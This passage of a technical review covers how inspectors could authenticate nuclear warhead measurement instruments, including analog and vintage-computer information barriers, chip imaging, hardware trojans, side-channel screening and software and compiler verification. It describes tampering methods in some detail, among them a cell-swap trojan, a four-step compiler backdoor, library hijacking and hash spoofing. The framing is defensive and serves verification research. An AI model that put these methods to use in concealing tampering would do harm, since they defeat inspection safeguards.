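| American demonstration system of 2000 | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS, Windows |
| Next-generation TRIS | AMD 586 and an FPGA | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
| UK–Norway barrier | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom software |
| IBX | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe built-in program |

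The last system, the IBX II, is Kütt and Glaser's own. It runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. The computer's 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with millions in processors of the early 1990s. Kütt and Glaser added two circuit cards, one to supply high voltage to the detector and one to convert its pulses into numbers. The program occupies about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

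The computer sorts each gamma ray into one of 256 channels, which takes about 50 millionths of a second. It records 262,144 gamma rays, or two to three minutes of measurement at a typical rate, and merges the channels into twelve broad bins. It then calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i and Tᵢ is the template's count. A small total means a match. Kütt and Glaser again used cobalt-60 with and without a weak caesium source, made 150 measurements of each, and could clearly separate the two groups.

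They gave two reasons for trusting such old electronics. A slow processor with little memory leaves hardly any room for a complicated switch. And a manufacturer in the 1970s is very unlikely to have planted a flaw that would defeat an inspection instrument nobody had yet designed and that has gone unnoticed ever since. Blind buying relies on the seller not knowing the buyer's purpose, but this purpose did not exist when the chip was made. The 6502 is also unusually well understood. Enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors.

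The argument from age holds only if the chip itself is old. The 6502 is still in production, which makes parts easier to get, but a newly made chip lacks this protection. A host could also put a modern chip containing a copy of the 6502 and a hidden circuit in an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser propose checking the chip's age or origin, or comparing its circuit with the known design by X-ray microscopy, but they had not yet done either. The inspector would also have to examine the Apple IIe's other chips and the commercial converter and high-voltage module on the cards.

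In a later Princeton paper, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020), the host punches the template's twelve secret numbers into a paper card, so no electronic memory has to keep them between inspections. The card holds 512 bits, of which 288 encode the template, 208 are arbitrary padding and 16 check for reading errors. At each inspection the instrument displays a cryptographic hash of the card, a string that would change if the host altered any hole. The padding prevents the inspector from finding the template by trying likely values until one gives the same hash.

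The inspector still has to trust the machine that calculates and displays the hash. Glaser and colleagues tested the comparison on data from a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, and all 100 measurements passed comfortably. All the measurements were of the same ball, so the test did not show whether the system would reject a plutonium decoy.

### The all-analog barrier

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, have removed the processor and the software. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, they send short bursts of neutrons through an object to a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time indicates a neutron's energy. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at particular energies. Uranium-235 does so at 8.8 electronvolts, and neutrons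 with that energy arrive after about 56 microseconds, so fewer neutrons reach the detector at that time if the object contains a lot of uranium-235.

The circuit counts neutrons only within an agreed time window. At each burst, a capacitor begins to charge at a constant rate, so its voltage measures the elapsed time. Two comparators, circuits that respond when a voltage passes a set level, open and close the window. Outside the window, a transistor diverts the detector's pulses to ground before they reach the rest of the circuit. During the window, the pulses pass to a stage that accepts only those of the right height for neutrons. A row of lights shows the total in binary.

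The circuit contains about 500 separate components, many of them resistors and transistors that any electronics supplier sells. Only 15 carry the raw detector pulses that might reveal secrets. The inspector can X-ray, test or take apart each one, unlike the transistors of a modern chip.

The inspector receives two counts instead of a red or green light and can apply the agreed statistical test to them, so no processor has to calculate the verdict. To stop the counts from revealing the object's composition, the host places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam during every measurement. Two identical objects still give the same result, but the inspector cannot tell how much of the absorption comes from the foil.

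At Pacific Northwest, Kowitt and colleagues used a 0.7-millimetre foil of uranium enriched to 91.7% as the genuine item and a 2-millimetre plate of depleted uranium as the decoy. They counted neutrons between 54 and 58 microseconds, where uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither isotope does. Dividing the first count rate by the second prevents a host from imitating uranium-235 with a material that absorbs neutrons at all energies. The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for the enriched foil and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the depleted plate. The gap is about six times the combined uncertainty, which chance would produce roughly once in a billion trials. A modern digital recorder gave similar ratios of 0.362 and 0.489.

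Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was easy because the two objects were at opposite extremes of enrichment. A host is more likely to remove part of the material. If that shifted the ratio by 0.011, a tenth of the gap, two measurements as precise as the one on enriched uranium would differ by about one standard error. The inspector would need roughly ten times as many counts to detect the shift at three standard errors. Kowitt and colleagues have also not tested plutonium or decoys of the right material in the wrong shape. Their neutron generator was unsteady, and count rates varied by more than 15% on one day. The six-sigma result uses only the two days without that instability.

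Kowitt and colleagues do not claim to have solved authentication, and they accept that someone could insert a malicious component during manufacture or shipping. They do not define a certification protocol, which would have to specify where the parts come from, how many to test destructively and how often to repeat the checks. Their study covers only the circuit board, not the detector, the high-voltage supply, the cables or the connection to the neutron generator.

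These omissions matter because a switch upstream of the board could defeat it. A hidden component in the detector could make the depleted uranium look enriched by suppressing about 23% of the pulses between 54 and 58 microseconds, which would lower the ratio from 0.482 to 0.372. The neutron burst would supply the timing. All 500 components on the board would still be genuine and work correctly. The window settings also need protection, since the operators set them by turning small adjustable resistors. If the host moved the first window away from the absorption energy when measuring both the reference item and the decoy, the two would give nearly the same ratio.

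### The price of simplicity

Simple electronics can measure as well as complex ones. The IBX II produced essentially the same spectrum as a modern commercial system with a comparable detector, because the detector's crystal, not the computer, limited the resolution. But both instruments use sodium iodide, which blurs neighbouring gamma-ray peaks. Separating the plutonium peaks at 642 and 646 keV requires a germanium detector, and Karpius and Williams warn that too simple an analyser would blur those peaks again. The simplest computers therefore suit template measurements, for which the inspector first needs a warhead known to be genuine. An attribute check of the plutonium ratio doesn't need such a warhead, but it requires more complex electronics.

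Old parts become scarce, and authentication uses them up, so Geelhood and colleagues advise buying enough at the start to last the instrument's whole life, including units that inspectors will take away for study. Treaty equipment can outlast its suppliers. Sandia National Laboratories redesigned its treaty inspection detector with modern parts and put the hardware through about 1,000 tests. For an instrument that measures warheads, authentication and certification would also have to be repeated after each redesign.

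Simple instruments are also harder to adapt. Polack and colleagues point out that negotiators may change the permitted measurements late in the talks, when engineers no longer have time to develop a new instrument. Engineers can adapt a programmable system quickly, but the inspector fears equipment that can be reprogrammed. Kowitt and colleagues concede that changing what the analog barrier measures means physically reconfiguring its circuit. They suggest adding more gated amplifiers so that the barrier could measure several windows at once. This would shorten inspections, but more components would carry sensitive pulses.

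## Examining circuit boards and chips

A simple design leaves less to examine, but the inspector still has to check whether the unit in the storage vault matches that design. The cheapest checks need only documents, a camera and good light, and leave the unit ready for use. The most expensive ones strip a chip layer by layer and destroy it, so the inspector can use them only on spare units. A later section explains how to choose the spares.

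### Trusted drawings and trusted copies

An inspector can learn about tampering from a photograph or X-ray image of a circuit only by comparing it with drawings or a copy already known to be good. Brotz explains how the inspector can obtain such a standard while engineers develop the equipment. The two states first agree on what the equipment should do. The designer then draws a schematic, converts it into a netlist (a list of components and their connections) and lays out the netlist on a physical board. At each stage the inspector checks the new product against the last one that passed. If they match, the new product becomes the standard for the next check.

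Some of these comparisons are exact, such as checking a chip's program bit for bit against a trusted copy. Others have to be functional, because a schematic and a finished board look nothing alike, and the inspector has to work out whether the board does what the schematic specifies and nothing more. Brotz expects functional comparisons to leave some doubt even when the inspector finds no discrepancy, and many of the tools for them are still being researched or do not exist. An inspector who first sees the equipment when it is complete can still compare it with the agreed functions, but with more difficulty and less certainty.

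A trojan in the original design is hard to find by imaging the chip, because the drawings contain it too and even the sharpest image will match them. Only comparing the schematic with the agreed functions can expose it.

The inspector also needs the design drawings. In *Increasing Inspectability of Hardware and Software for Arms Control and Nonproliferation Regimes* (2001), White, who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wanted both states to have the schematic and gate layout of every chip in the system. Manufacturers rarely publish these, so he suggested LEON, an openly published processor design made for the European Space Agency. It needs about 35,000 logic gates, the elementary circuits that combine ones and zeros. White conceded that complete openness was probably unattainable because neither state was likely to make its own version of every mass-produced part. Both would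 have to rely on functional tests for some parts.

### Checks that leave the unit intact

Companies that buy electronics for weapons already examine parts in roughly this order of cost, mainly to catch counterfeits. Curtiss-Wright's *Verification of Authenticity Testing Requirements* (2023) starts with documents and packaging, then covers the part's outer appearance, a mechanical inspection, signs of resurfacing or re-marking, and X-rays, in that order.

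A treaty inspector would likewise start by checking every component against the parts list, reading its markings and comparing the board with photographs of a trusted one. This can reveal an extra or missing component, or a moved connection on the outside of the board. It cannot show what is inside a chip's package, so a substitute chip with convincing markings will pass.

Visual inspection also misses connections buried inside a board with more than two layers, so the Mayak guidelines allowed only two. The University of Florida lecture slides *X ray Tomography Applications for Electronics* (2021) describe two methods for boards with more layers. An examiner can scrape off the protective coating, then photograph and remove each layer in turn. Or the examiner can use computed tomography, which combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture and leaves the board whole.

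Ordinary X-ray equipment is portable enough for an inspection. *Preliminary report for using X-rays as verification and authentication tool* (Esch, Desimone and Lakis, 2016) describes tests at Los Alamos of a 12-pound (about 5.4 kg) battery-powered X-ray generator with a dental sensor. The best images, which took 40 to 50 pulses, or about two seconds, showed the copper traces on a board and the fine wires that join a chip to its legs. When the team added a wire to one board, the new image showed it.

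The images did not show the logic inside the chips, because the system could only detect copper and heavier metals down to about 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), which is far too coarse for transistors. Two chips that did the same job but were made more than 20 years apart looked quite different, apparently because the newer one had a metal shield. An inspector who compared them without knowing their history might mistake a legitimate replacement for tampering.

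Esch and colleagues therefore saw the method mainly as a way to detect changes between visits. The inspector would X-ray the unit before leaving, X-ray it again on return and subtract one image from the other. They thought it would be "very hard to argue" that X-rays could show that a unit had been built correctly in the first place.

Electrical measurements also check what a part does. They work well for the separate components of the analog barrier, because a resistor or single transistor has only a few properties to measure. For a complete chip, the inspector can measure leakage current and signal delays, but these properties also vary among genuine chips and change with age. A trojan may leave all ordinary outputs correct until it is triggered.

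### Opening a chip

The information barriers likely to be used in inspections contain chips with millions of components around 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in size, 400 times smaller than the finest detail in the Los Alamos images. Kowitt and colleagues conclude that current techniques cannot confirm that so many transistors contain no undeclared logic. An inspector can still learn a good deal by opening the chip.

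*SoK* (2026), by Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, reviews 187 publications and describes the process of examining a chip. The examiner first removes the package, usually with acid if it is plastic, to expose the piece of silicon inside, called the die. The examiner can then compare the die's size and surface with those of a trusted chip. This may reveal a different chip under a genuine label, but the upper layers of wiring still cover most of the circuit.

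The examiner often cuts through one chip to learn how thick each layer is and what it is made of. On another chip, the examiner removes the layers in turn by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions. An electron microscope photographs each layer in small tiles. Software joins the tiles, aligns the layers, identifies the wires and transistors, and reconstructs a netlist, which the examiner can compare with the approved one.

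Errors can occur at every stage. Dust hides a connection, uneven etching removes part of a layer, and closely spaced wires blur together. According to Karadağ and colleagues, a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip, and people still have to correct the software's mistakes. The equipment for preparing and imaging samples costs millions of dollars. The examination also destroys the chips, so the one that will measure the warhead could still differ from those examined.

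Published research also lags behind manufacturing. Most studies that disclose a chip's generation examine chips from the 180 to 28 nanometre generations, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover generations of 22 nanometres or below, and none covers the newest transistor type, in production since about 2022. Government laboratories may be able to do more than they publish. The lag matters less for a warhead instrument, because the measurement does not need a modern processor and the two states can choose an old one.

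### How finely X-rays can see

X-ray tomography could in principle avoid the damage and errors caused by removing layers. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports the progress of a laboratory system at NIST and compares it with other equipment. The table shows the paper's figures beside those from Los Alamos.

| X-ray method | Finest detail | What it needs |
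|---|---|---|
| Portable generator at Los Alamos | About 20,000 nm | Battery power and a dental sensor |
| Commercial tomography | Typically 300–1,000 nm | A laboratory instrument |
| NIST laboratory system | 75–80 nm | A chip thinned to about 12 micrometres |
| Synchrotron | Down to 4 nm | A particle accelerator |

The NIST team scanned part of a 130-nanometre-generation chip with wiring features 160 nanometres across. A new detector let them scan about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours for the earlier detector. Their analysis of the new images indicates that a scan of less than two hours would have given comparable quality.

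This is a large improvement, but the scanned region was tiny. A chip one millimetre square with circuit layers of the same total thickness would contain nearly 2,800 such regions. Scanning them all would take just over three years at ten hours each, or about eight months at two hours. The team had also ground away most of the silicon and left only six circuit layers, so the chip could not go back into an instrument. A resolution of 75 nanometres is still too coarse to resolve 50-nanometre features.

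### Trojans that look like the original

Better microscopes may not solve the problem, because two circuits with different functions can look the same. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues studied this in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), using published electron-microscope images of chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations. Designers assemble such chips from a library of small standard circuits, called cells, that each perform a simple operation. The study assumed that an attacker at the factory, or someone who intercepted the design files, would replace a cell with another of the same width from the same library.

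Dorschel and colleagues averaged up to 50 examples of each cell to remove imaging noise. They compared the positions of the vias, the vertical connections between layers, in every pair of equally wide cells with different functions. They could easily distinguish most pairs, but five pairs in the 28-nanometre library had identical via patterns, as did one pair in each of the 40- and 90-nanometre libraries. The 65-nanometre library had none. Most of the very similar pairs had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and a cell that inverts it.

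To show what an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design files of a small processor. Replacing three cells in a 65-nanometre version, or two in a 28-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest level of access. None of the wiring had to move. They did not manufacture the altered chips, but they had images of nearly all the cells involved.

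This falls short of a working hidden switch. The altered access check is always wrong, so a test that attempts a forbidden operation would expose it. Similarly, a cell swap that permanently turned red results green would fail the first test with an object that should not pass. The researchers acknowledge that a switch that waits for a trigger would need many more replacements, and each one would give the inspector another chance to notice the tampering.

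They also limit their claim to the images they used. Some electron-microscope techniques can show differences in doping, the impurities added to silicon to control how it conducts, and might tell some of the matching cells apart. Applying those techniques evenly to a whole chip would be costly. An attacker with more control over the factory could also alter the doping. Earlier researchers had shown that this could change a circuit without leaving an obvious mark in an image.

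A cheaper defence is to identify the indistinguishable pairs of cells in advance and design the chip without them. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on chip area or speed. But they assume an honest designer and a dishonest manufacturer. In an arms inspection the host may control both design and manufacture, so the inspector would have to take part in choosing the cells.

### Programmable chips and Sandia's TRIS

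Even a perfect image of the silicon is not enough to authenticate a programmable chip such as an FPGA, because its transistors and wires are the same whatever circuit the user has loaded into it. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* therefore separates the integrity of the manufacturer's silicon from that of the user's loaded design, and an inspector has to check both.

A chip may contain functions unknown to the inspector. USC Information Sciences Institute's *BRACE* project page reports that FPGA makers commonly include undisclosed functions for purposes such as self-testing and hiding known faults. These functions need not be malicious, but they give the host places to hide a switch or ways to deliver a trigger.

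The loaded design is a file of configuration bits called a bitstream. Manufacturers usually do not disclose which bit controls which part of the chip, so researchers have had to infer this by changing one element of a design at a time and observing how the file changes. Karadağ and colleagues found no peer-reviewed public tool that could turn an arbitrary bitstream back into a netlist. Several studies claim complete success, but only on very small test circuits. An unused component may be impossible to tell from one in its default setting. An inspector can compare two bitstreams exactly, but working out what an unfamiliar one does is much harder.

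Sandia developed the first version of its template instrument, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), between 1999 and 2001. Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* that this version contained a complex programmable logic device, a smaller relative of the FPGA, whose data the software authentication did not cover. An inspector could therefore confirm the processor's software without learning anything about what this chip contained. The multichannel analyser also sat outside the protected case.

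In the next generation, Sandia moved the analyser inside the case and found a way to check the programmable chip. The chip was part of the converter that turns the detector's signal into numbers, so a switch there could have altered the measurement before it reached the trusted processor. The manufacturer's tools could read back the chip's contents, but including them in the instrument would have added software that was difficult to authenticate. The team instead wrote its own routine, which sends the chip a 9-bit address, receives 304 bits, and repeats until it has the whole configuration. A 9-bit address allows at most 512 requests, so the configuration can be at most 155,648 bits, or about 19 kilobytes.

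The arrangement of the data varied by address, so the routine had to treat each address separately. Once the routine worked, the instrument could calculate a single hash of all its firmware, and the inspector could compare it with the hash of the approved version.

That closed the gap in the original system, provided the chip returned its true contents and the processor ran the reading routine as written. A substitute chip could store the approved bits and return them on request while running a different circuit. To rule this out, the inspector would have to open chips from sample units. In *Vintage Verification*, Kütt and Glaser (2017) also criticised TRIS for its mostly closed hardware, which included a processor with about 4 million transistors and an FPGA. Hashing the firmware does not authenticate the silicon of either chip.

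Sandia also made the case easier to check. The original method scanned the steel with electric currents, which was sensitive but took about 20 minutes. The new method heats the surface with a flash and records how the heat spreads. Within a few seconds, it revealed all but the smallest of the holes that experts had drilled and repaired. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* describes a third version of the system, which has newer computing hardware and a rearranged enclosure, partly to make authentication and certification easier.

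Programmable logic has advantages too. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* proposes an FPGA because it can perform the required operations with fewer unnecessary functions than a microprocessor. Sandia National Laboratories' 2019 patent, *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification*, describes a way to check an FPGA while it runs. The designer adds a small circuit to the loaded design, and this circuit and an outside device generate sequences of numbers from the same secret key. The sequences match if the approved design is running. The inspector doesn't have to read out the configuration, but must still establish beforehand that the approved design is trustworthy.

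### Power and timing fingerprints

An inspector can check a chip without opening it by measuring how it behaves. A chip's power use varies with the operations it performs, and an added circuit may draw extra current or delay a signal. Engineers call these unintended traces side channels. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) propose using side channels to screen every chip, because detailed forensic examination takes days to weeks per device.

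In one method, the examiner first records the power use of chips known to be good while they perform a fixed task. A machine-learning model learns the normal pattern and scores each new chip by how far its power use departs from that pattern. The examiner sets the threshold so that 1% to 5% of good chips will fail, and sends every chip that fails for closer examination.

That rate may suit a factory but is awkward in a treaty. If an honest host's instrument contains 40 chips and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one good chip fails is about 33% at a 1% false-alarm rate and about 87% at 5%. If a chip failed, the inspector would have to destroy it to settle the question or accuse the host on weak evidence. A more lenient threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let more altered chips through.

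The method also needs trusted chips from which to learn the normal pattern, and the examiner has to repeat the learning for each chip type and task, and may have to repeat it after a firmware change. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, try to avoid the need for trusted chips by analysing a chip's electromagnetic emissions statistically. They tested encryption circuits containing four different trojans and could clearly separate trojan-free operation from operation with an activated trojan. However, an inspector must activate the trojan to get that separation.

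Thummala and colleagues included a similar limit in their experiment. They altered a microcontroller's firmware in four ways, one of which added a hidden command that revealed a secret value. The test task never used this command, so they did not expect the power measurements to expose it. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about physical changes to a chip, because all four changes were in firmware.

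Power traces can reveal the data a chip is processing, so a host is unlikely to let inspectors record them while the instrument measures a secret item. Inspectors could then take fingerprints only during tests on unclassified sources, when a switch that responds to weapons-grade plutonium would be inactive.

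## Checking software and firmware

Even if every chip in an instrument is genuine, the result depends on the program those chips run. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor carries out. The inspector reads the source code but the instrument runs the binary, so the inspector needs to verify every step from one to the other. The same applies to firmware, the software stored inside a device to run its hardware.

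| What must be true | How the inspector can check |
|---|---|
| The source code does only the agreed measurement | Specialists read it, with tools that trace what affects the result |
| The compiler adds nothing of its own | The inspector rebuilds the compiler with an unrelated one |
| The binary comes from that source code | The inspector compiles the source and compares the two binaries bit for bit |
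| The instrument contains that binary | The inspector reads the memory chip on separate equipment |
| Nothing else changes the result | The inspector accounts for every other program, memory and setting |

A dishonest host needs to break only one of these links.

### What the host hands over

Geelhood and colleagues would require the host to deliver the commented source code and binaries of all the software on the system, the compilers and libraries used to build it, and build instructions. The inspector's team would then compile the source code itself and check that the resulting binary matched both the one the host submitted and the one in the instrument. If the host submitted clean source code but installed something else, the binaries would differ. To make them match, the host would have to put the hidden switch into the source code, where a reviewer could find it, or into the compiler.

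In 2001, White described a "perfect" system in which both states would also have the source code of the compilers and chip-design tools. ROM-DOS, the small operating system used in the American demonstration system of 2000, was far from this ideal. Its source code cost each party about $10,000, and rebuilding it required five compilers and assemblers whose own source code was closed. White preferred eCos, a free operating system for small devices, because its source code and all its build tools were public. Developers could shrink it to four kilobytes by removing the parts they did not need.

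White's laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, was also writing guidance for checking arms-control software. According to *Software Authentication* (2001), the guidance combined established criteria with newer methods and had to allow for secret data inside the software and rapid changes in monitoring technology. *Strengthening Software Authentication with the ROSE Software Suite* (White, 2006) added conditions for the review itself. The developer should not know exactly which checks the inspector will make. The inspector should not have to rush or work only in the developer's presence, and should keep the right to test the software again years later, when better tools may exist.

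### Reading the source code

Reviewers can read a short program more thoroughly than a long one, so Geelhood and colleagues prohibit unused code, unused variables and code that modifies itself. Constants, such as the plutonium threshold, belong in a separate read-only block. Only one module may control the pass and fail lights, and the inspector's team would search the whole package for any other instruction that uses those outputs.

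White gives an example of an instruction the reviewers are looking for: "Every Friday, pass the third container measured." He argues that testing with different inputs cannot find it because it depends on the clock. An inspector who could set the clock might find it, but only by simulating a Friday and measuring three containers in a row, the third of which should fail.

Testing becomes much harder when the order of events matters. White cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients huge overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The fault appeared when an operator entered a setting, cleared it and entered another. Ten different inputs can be entered in about 3.6 million orders.

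Source review can find such a switch without activating it. In backward slicing, a reviewer starts from the variable that turns on the green light and uses a program to list every line that could affect it. If the list includes a line that reads the clock, the reviewer needs to find out why. Forward slicing starts from the clock and lists everything it can affect. *Using Rose and Compass for Authentication* (White, 2009) describes both methods in ROSE, Livermore's open-source tool for analysing programs.

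ROSE can also detect an attack that exploits how compilers combine files. In C and C++, a program may define each function or data structure only once, but compilers usually process one file at a time and do not enforce this rule across files. If two files define the same item, the build uses the first and ignores the other. The build instructions determine which comes first, so a reviewer who reads each source file separately may not notice that the genuine routine never runs. White reports that his colleague Quinlan demonstrated a working attack of this kind in five files totaling fewer than 60 lines. ROSE caught it because it examines the whole program at once.

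The programming language affects how many such tricks are possible. White's 2005 paper, *Computer Language Choices in Arms Control and Nonproliferation Regimes*, compared C with the more elaborate C++ and found programs in simpler languages easier to authenticate. One of his colleagues remarked that he would use C++ if he wanted to rig a voting machine and hide the deception. Livermore therefore wrote coding rules for both languages. For example, programs may not load outside libraries while running, and C++ programs may not use virtual methods, which leave the choice of routine until the program runs. The developers can run the same automatic checks as the inspector, so an honest host can remove suspicious constructions before the review.

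By 2009 ROSE had more than 150 such automatic checks, but White warned that it was easy to write a check that covered only part of its rule. Even a program that passes them all may contain a hidden switch whose code complies with every rule. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write harmful code that looks innocent, shows how well they can conceal such a switch.

For a few key routines, a mathematical proof can provide more assurance than reading the code. For example, a routine might receive a calculated mass and be required to turn on the green light only if the mass is at or above the threshold. A proof can establish that the routine meets this requirement for every possible mass, including values nobody would think to test. The proof would not show that the routine received a correct mass, so the inspector would need further proofs or reviews for the code that calculates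 it. A proof about source code also applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. White lists formal proof among the techniques that ROSE could support by passing a program to outside tools.

### Thompson's compiler backdoor

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears in no source code. His attack exploits the common practice of writing a compiler in the language it compiles and using the existing version to compile the next one. The attack, which White retells, has four steps.

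1. The attacker adds a few lines to the compiler's source code. When the compiler processes the Unix login program, these lines make it add a secret way in.
2. The attacker adds more lines that recognise the compiler's own source code. When the compiler processes that code, they insert both sets of added lines into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source code and installs the resulting binary as the standard compiler.
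4. The attacker deletes all the added lines from the source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But when someone recompiles the compiler from that source, the installed binary recognises the source and inserts both sets of lines again. Every later version contains the backdoor as long as the binary still recognises the source.

In a warhead instrument, a compiler supplied by the host could insert a backdoor into the routine that compares the plutonium mass with the threshold. If the inspector used the same compiler, both binaries would contain the backdoor and would pass the exact-match check that Geelhood and colleagues require.

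Comparing the host's compiler with one bought anonymously would not expose a backdoor that was present in every copy sold. Such a backdoor would be difficult to aim at an inspection instrument, because the compiler would have to recognise a program that nobody had yet written. A host that chose an obscure compiler or used its own could target the instrument much more easily. Thompson also warned that an assembler, a loader or the microcode inside a processor could contain the same kind of backdoor, and that it would be harder to detect at lower levels.

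### Diverse double-compiling

One response would be to check every compiler in the chain that produced the current one, back to the first. David Wheeler proposed diverse double-compiling to avoid this. The inspector needs the suspect compiler's binary, its source code and a second, unrelated compiler.

First, the inspector uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, which produces an intermediate compiler. Its bytes will differ from those of the suspect binary, because two compilers rarely generate the same machine instructions. But if the intermediate compiler and the suspect binary are both faithful to that source code, they should turn any given program into the same output.

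Next, the inspector uses the intermediate compiler to compile the same source code again and compares the resulting binary bit for bit with the original suspect binary. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and can reproduce itself exactly, the two will be identical. If it contains Thompson's backdoor, only the original binary will contain the extra instructions, because the second compiler never inserted them.

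The method depends on the second compiler not containing the same backdoor. The second compiler can be slow, produce inefficient programs or even contain a different backdoor, provided it compiles this source code correctly. A very simple compiler is a good choice because there is less code to examine. White repeats Wheeler's advice to choose a compiler with a different origin, from a different period, and to run it on a different operating system and processor. The inspector can also rename variables or change the spacing in the source code, which should leave the output unchanged but may prevent a hidden routine from recognising its target.

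The inspecting state could do all this at home on its own computers and choose the second compiler without telling the host. The host would then have to corrupt a compiler it could not identify in advance. The main practical difficulty is that a simple or old compiler may be unable to compile a modern one's source code. The two states can avoid this by agreeing on a small compiler written in a basic form of C.

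If the two binaries match, the compiler's binary corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read that source code, since a backdoor written in it would appear in both binaries. A mismatch does not prove cheating, because a recorded date or an ambiguity in the programming language can make the binaries differ.

### Rebuilding the program exactly

The same innocent differences can make the instrument's own program fail the comparison. A compiler may record the time, the name of the source code folder, or the files in whatever order the computer listed them. Brotz adds that the output varies with the compiler and its settings. Geelhood and colleagues want both an exact match and a build date that the inspector can extract from each piece of software. Both requirements can be met only if the builders agree on a fixed date to record, because the inspector will rebuild the program on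 a different day.

A reproducible build gives the same bytes every time. Several free operating systems aim for this. By 2025, automated tests could reproduce more than nine in ten packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. An instrument's program should be easier to reproduce, because it is far smaller and its builders can choose every compiler setting in advance.

A related effort, bootstrapping, tries to reduce the amount of ready-made binary code that anyone has to trust. It starts with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte. This program builds a slightly more capable tool from readable source code, that tool builds another, and so on up to a standard compiler. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, another free operating system, announced a sequence that began with a program of 357 bytes, although Guix still used a much larger ready-made program to direct the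 build. Anyone relying on bootstrapping must also trust the processor and operating system that run the first step.

A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also produce a binary that behaves differently from what the source code suggests. White describes a function in Microsoft's Internet Explorer that stored a password in memory and then overwrote it with zeros. The compiler's optimiser removed the overwriting step as unnecessary, so the password stayed in memory. The same change in an information barrier could leave a secret spectrum in memory when the software was supposed to erase it. Livermore's rules therefore call for turning optimisation off.

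For this reason, reviewers should examine the binary as well as the source code. In a comparison that White reports, automatic checks of the source code and of the binary found most of the same bad programming practices, but each could miss some that the other caught. The binary is harder to understand because it has lost the names and structure that programmers gave their data. The IBX II, Kütt and Glaser's Apple IIe instrument, has a 4,000-byte program. A specialist can read the machine instructions of a program that small directly, which makes the compiler much less important.

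### Why a matching hash is not enough

The inspector has a trusted binary and needs to know that the instrument contains it. The usual method is to compare hashes, as with the TRIS firmware. If the inspector types in a new number for each hash calculation, the instrument cannot display a result it stored earlier.

But if the instrument calculates its own hash, an unapproved program can produce the correct hash, as a substitute chip could, by using a clean copy of the approved binary kept in spare memory. The copy takes little space, since the memory in the IBX could hold about 8,000 copies of a 64-kilobyte program. The inspector could fill all the unused memory with random data and include it in the hash, which would leave almost nowhere to hide the copy. Even then, the unapproved program might make room by compressing the approved one. AI chips that attest to their own firmware raise the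 same problem.

A safer check is to remove the memory chip and read it on the inspector's own equipment. Geelhood and colleagues therefore want the chips that the inspector may select for examination placed in sockets and the others soldered in place. They also suggest that at each power-up the instrument compare its startup software with an image on a randomly selected write-once chip. But the startup software runs first, so a corrupted version would control the instrument before the comparison began.

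A correct hash of the program also fails to verify files outside it. Many programs rely on external libraries, and an operating system may use an environment variable, a setting stored outside the program, to locate them. The host could leave the approved program and library untouched, add an altered library in another folder, and change the setting so that the program loads the altered one. The hashes of both approved files would still match. Vavrek and colleagues exploited the same reliance on outside code when they used a hidden script to replace two library routines.

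Livermore's rule against loading libraries at run time closes much of this gap, because the builder instead copies the library routines into the program itself, where one hash covers everything. Removing the operating system also removes its environment variables.

Other processors in the instrument need their own checks. If the firmware in a commercial multichannel analyser altered the spectrum, the main computer would run approved software on false data. The unchecked programmable chip in the first TRIS left a similar gap. Geelhood and colleagues want the documents to identify every memory that keeps its contents without power, and what each should contain. The instrument should reload or check those contents at power-up and power-down.

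The program can also change after the inspector has checked it. For the computers that would monitor the Mayak store, Geelhood and colleagues thought preventing software tampering during installation might be practically impossible. They proposed logging every change and taking away a complete copy of the installed software for analysis. Both states would receive exact copies of any later upgrade well before it was installed, so the inspector could examine it privately.

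Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering* describes existing checks for tampering as outdated and easy for a motivated adversary to defeat. The laboratory is promoting its own alternative, fuzz testing. This criticism is fair for a hash of only the main program, but much less fair for an independent reading of every memory chip in an instrument with no operating system.

### Hardware from the host, firmware from the inspector

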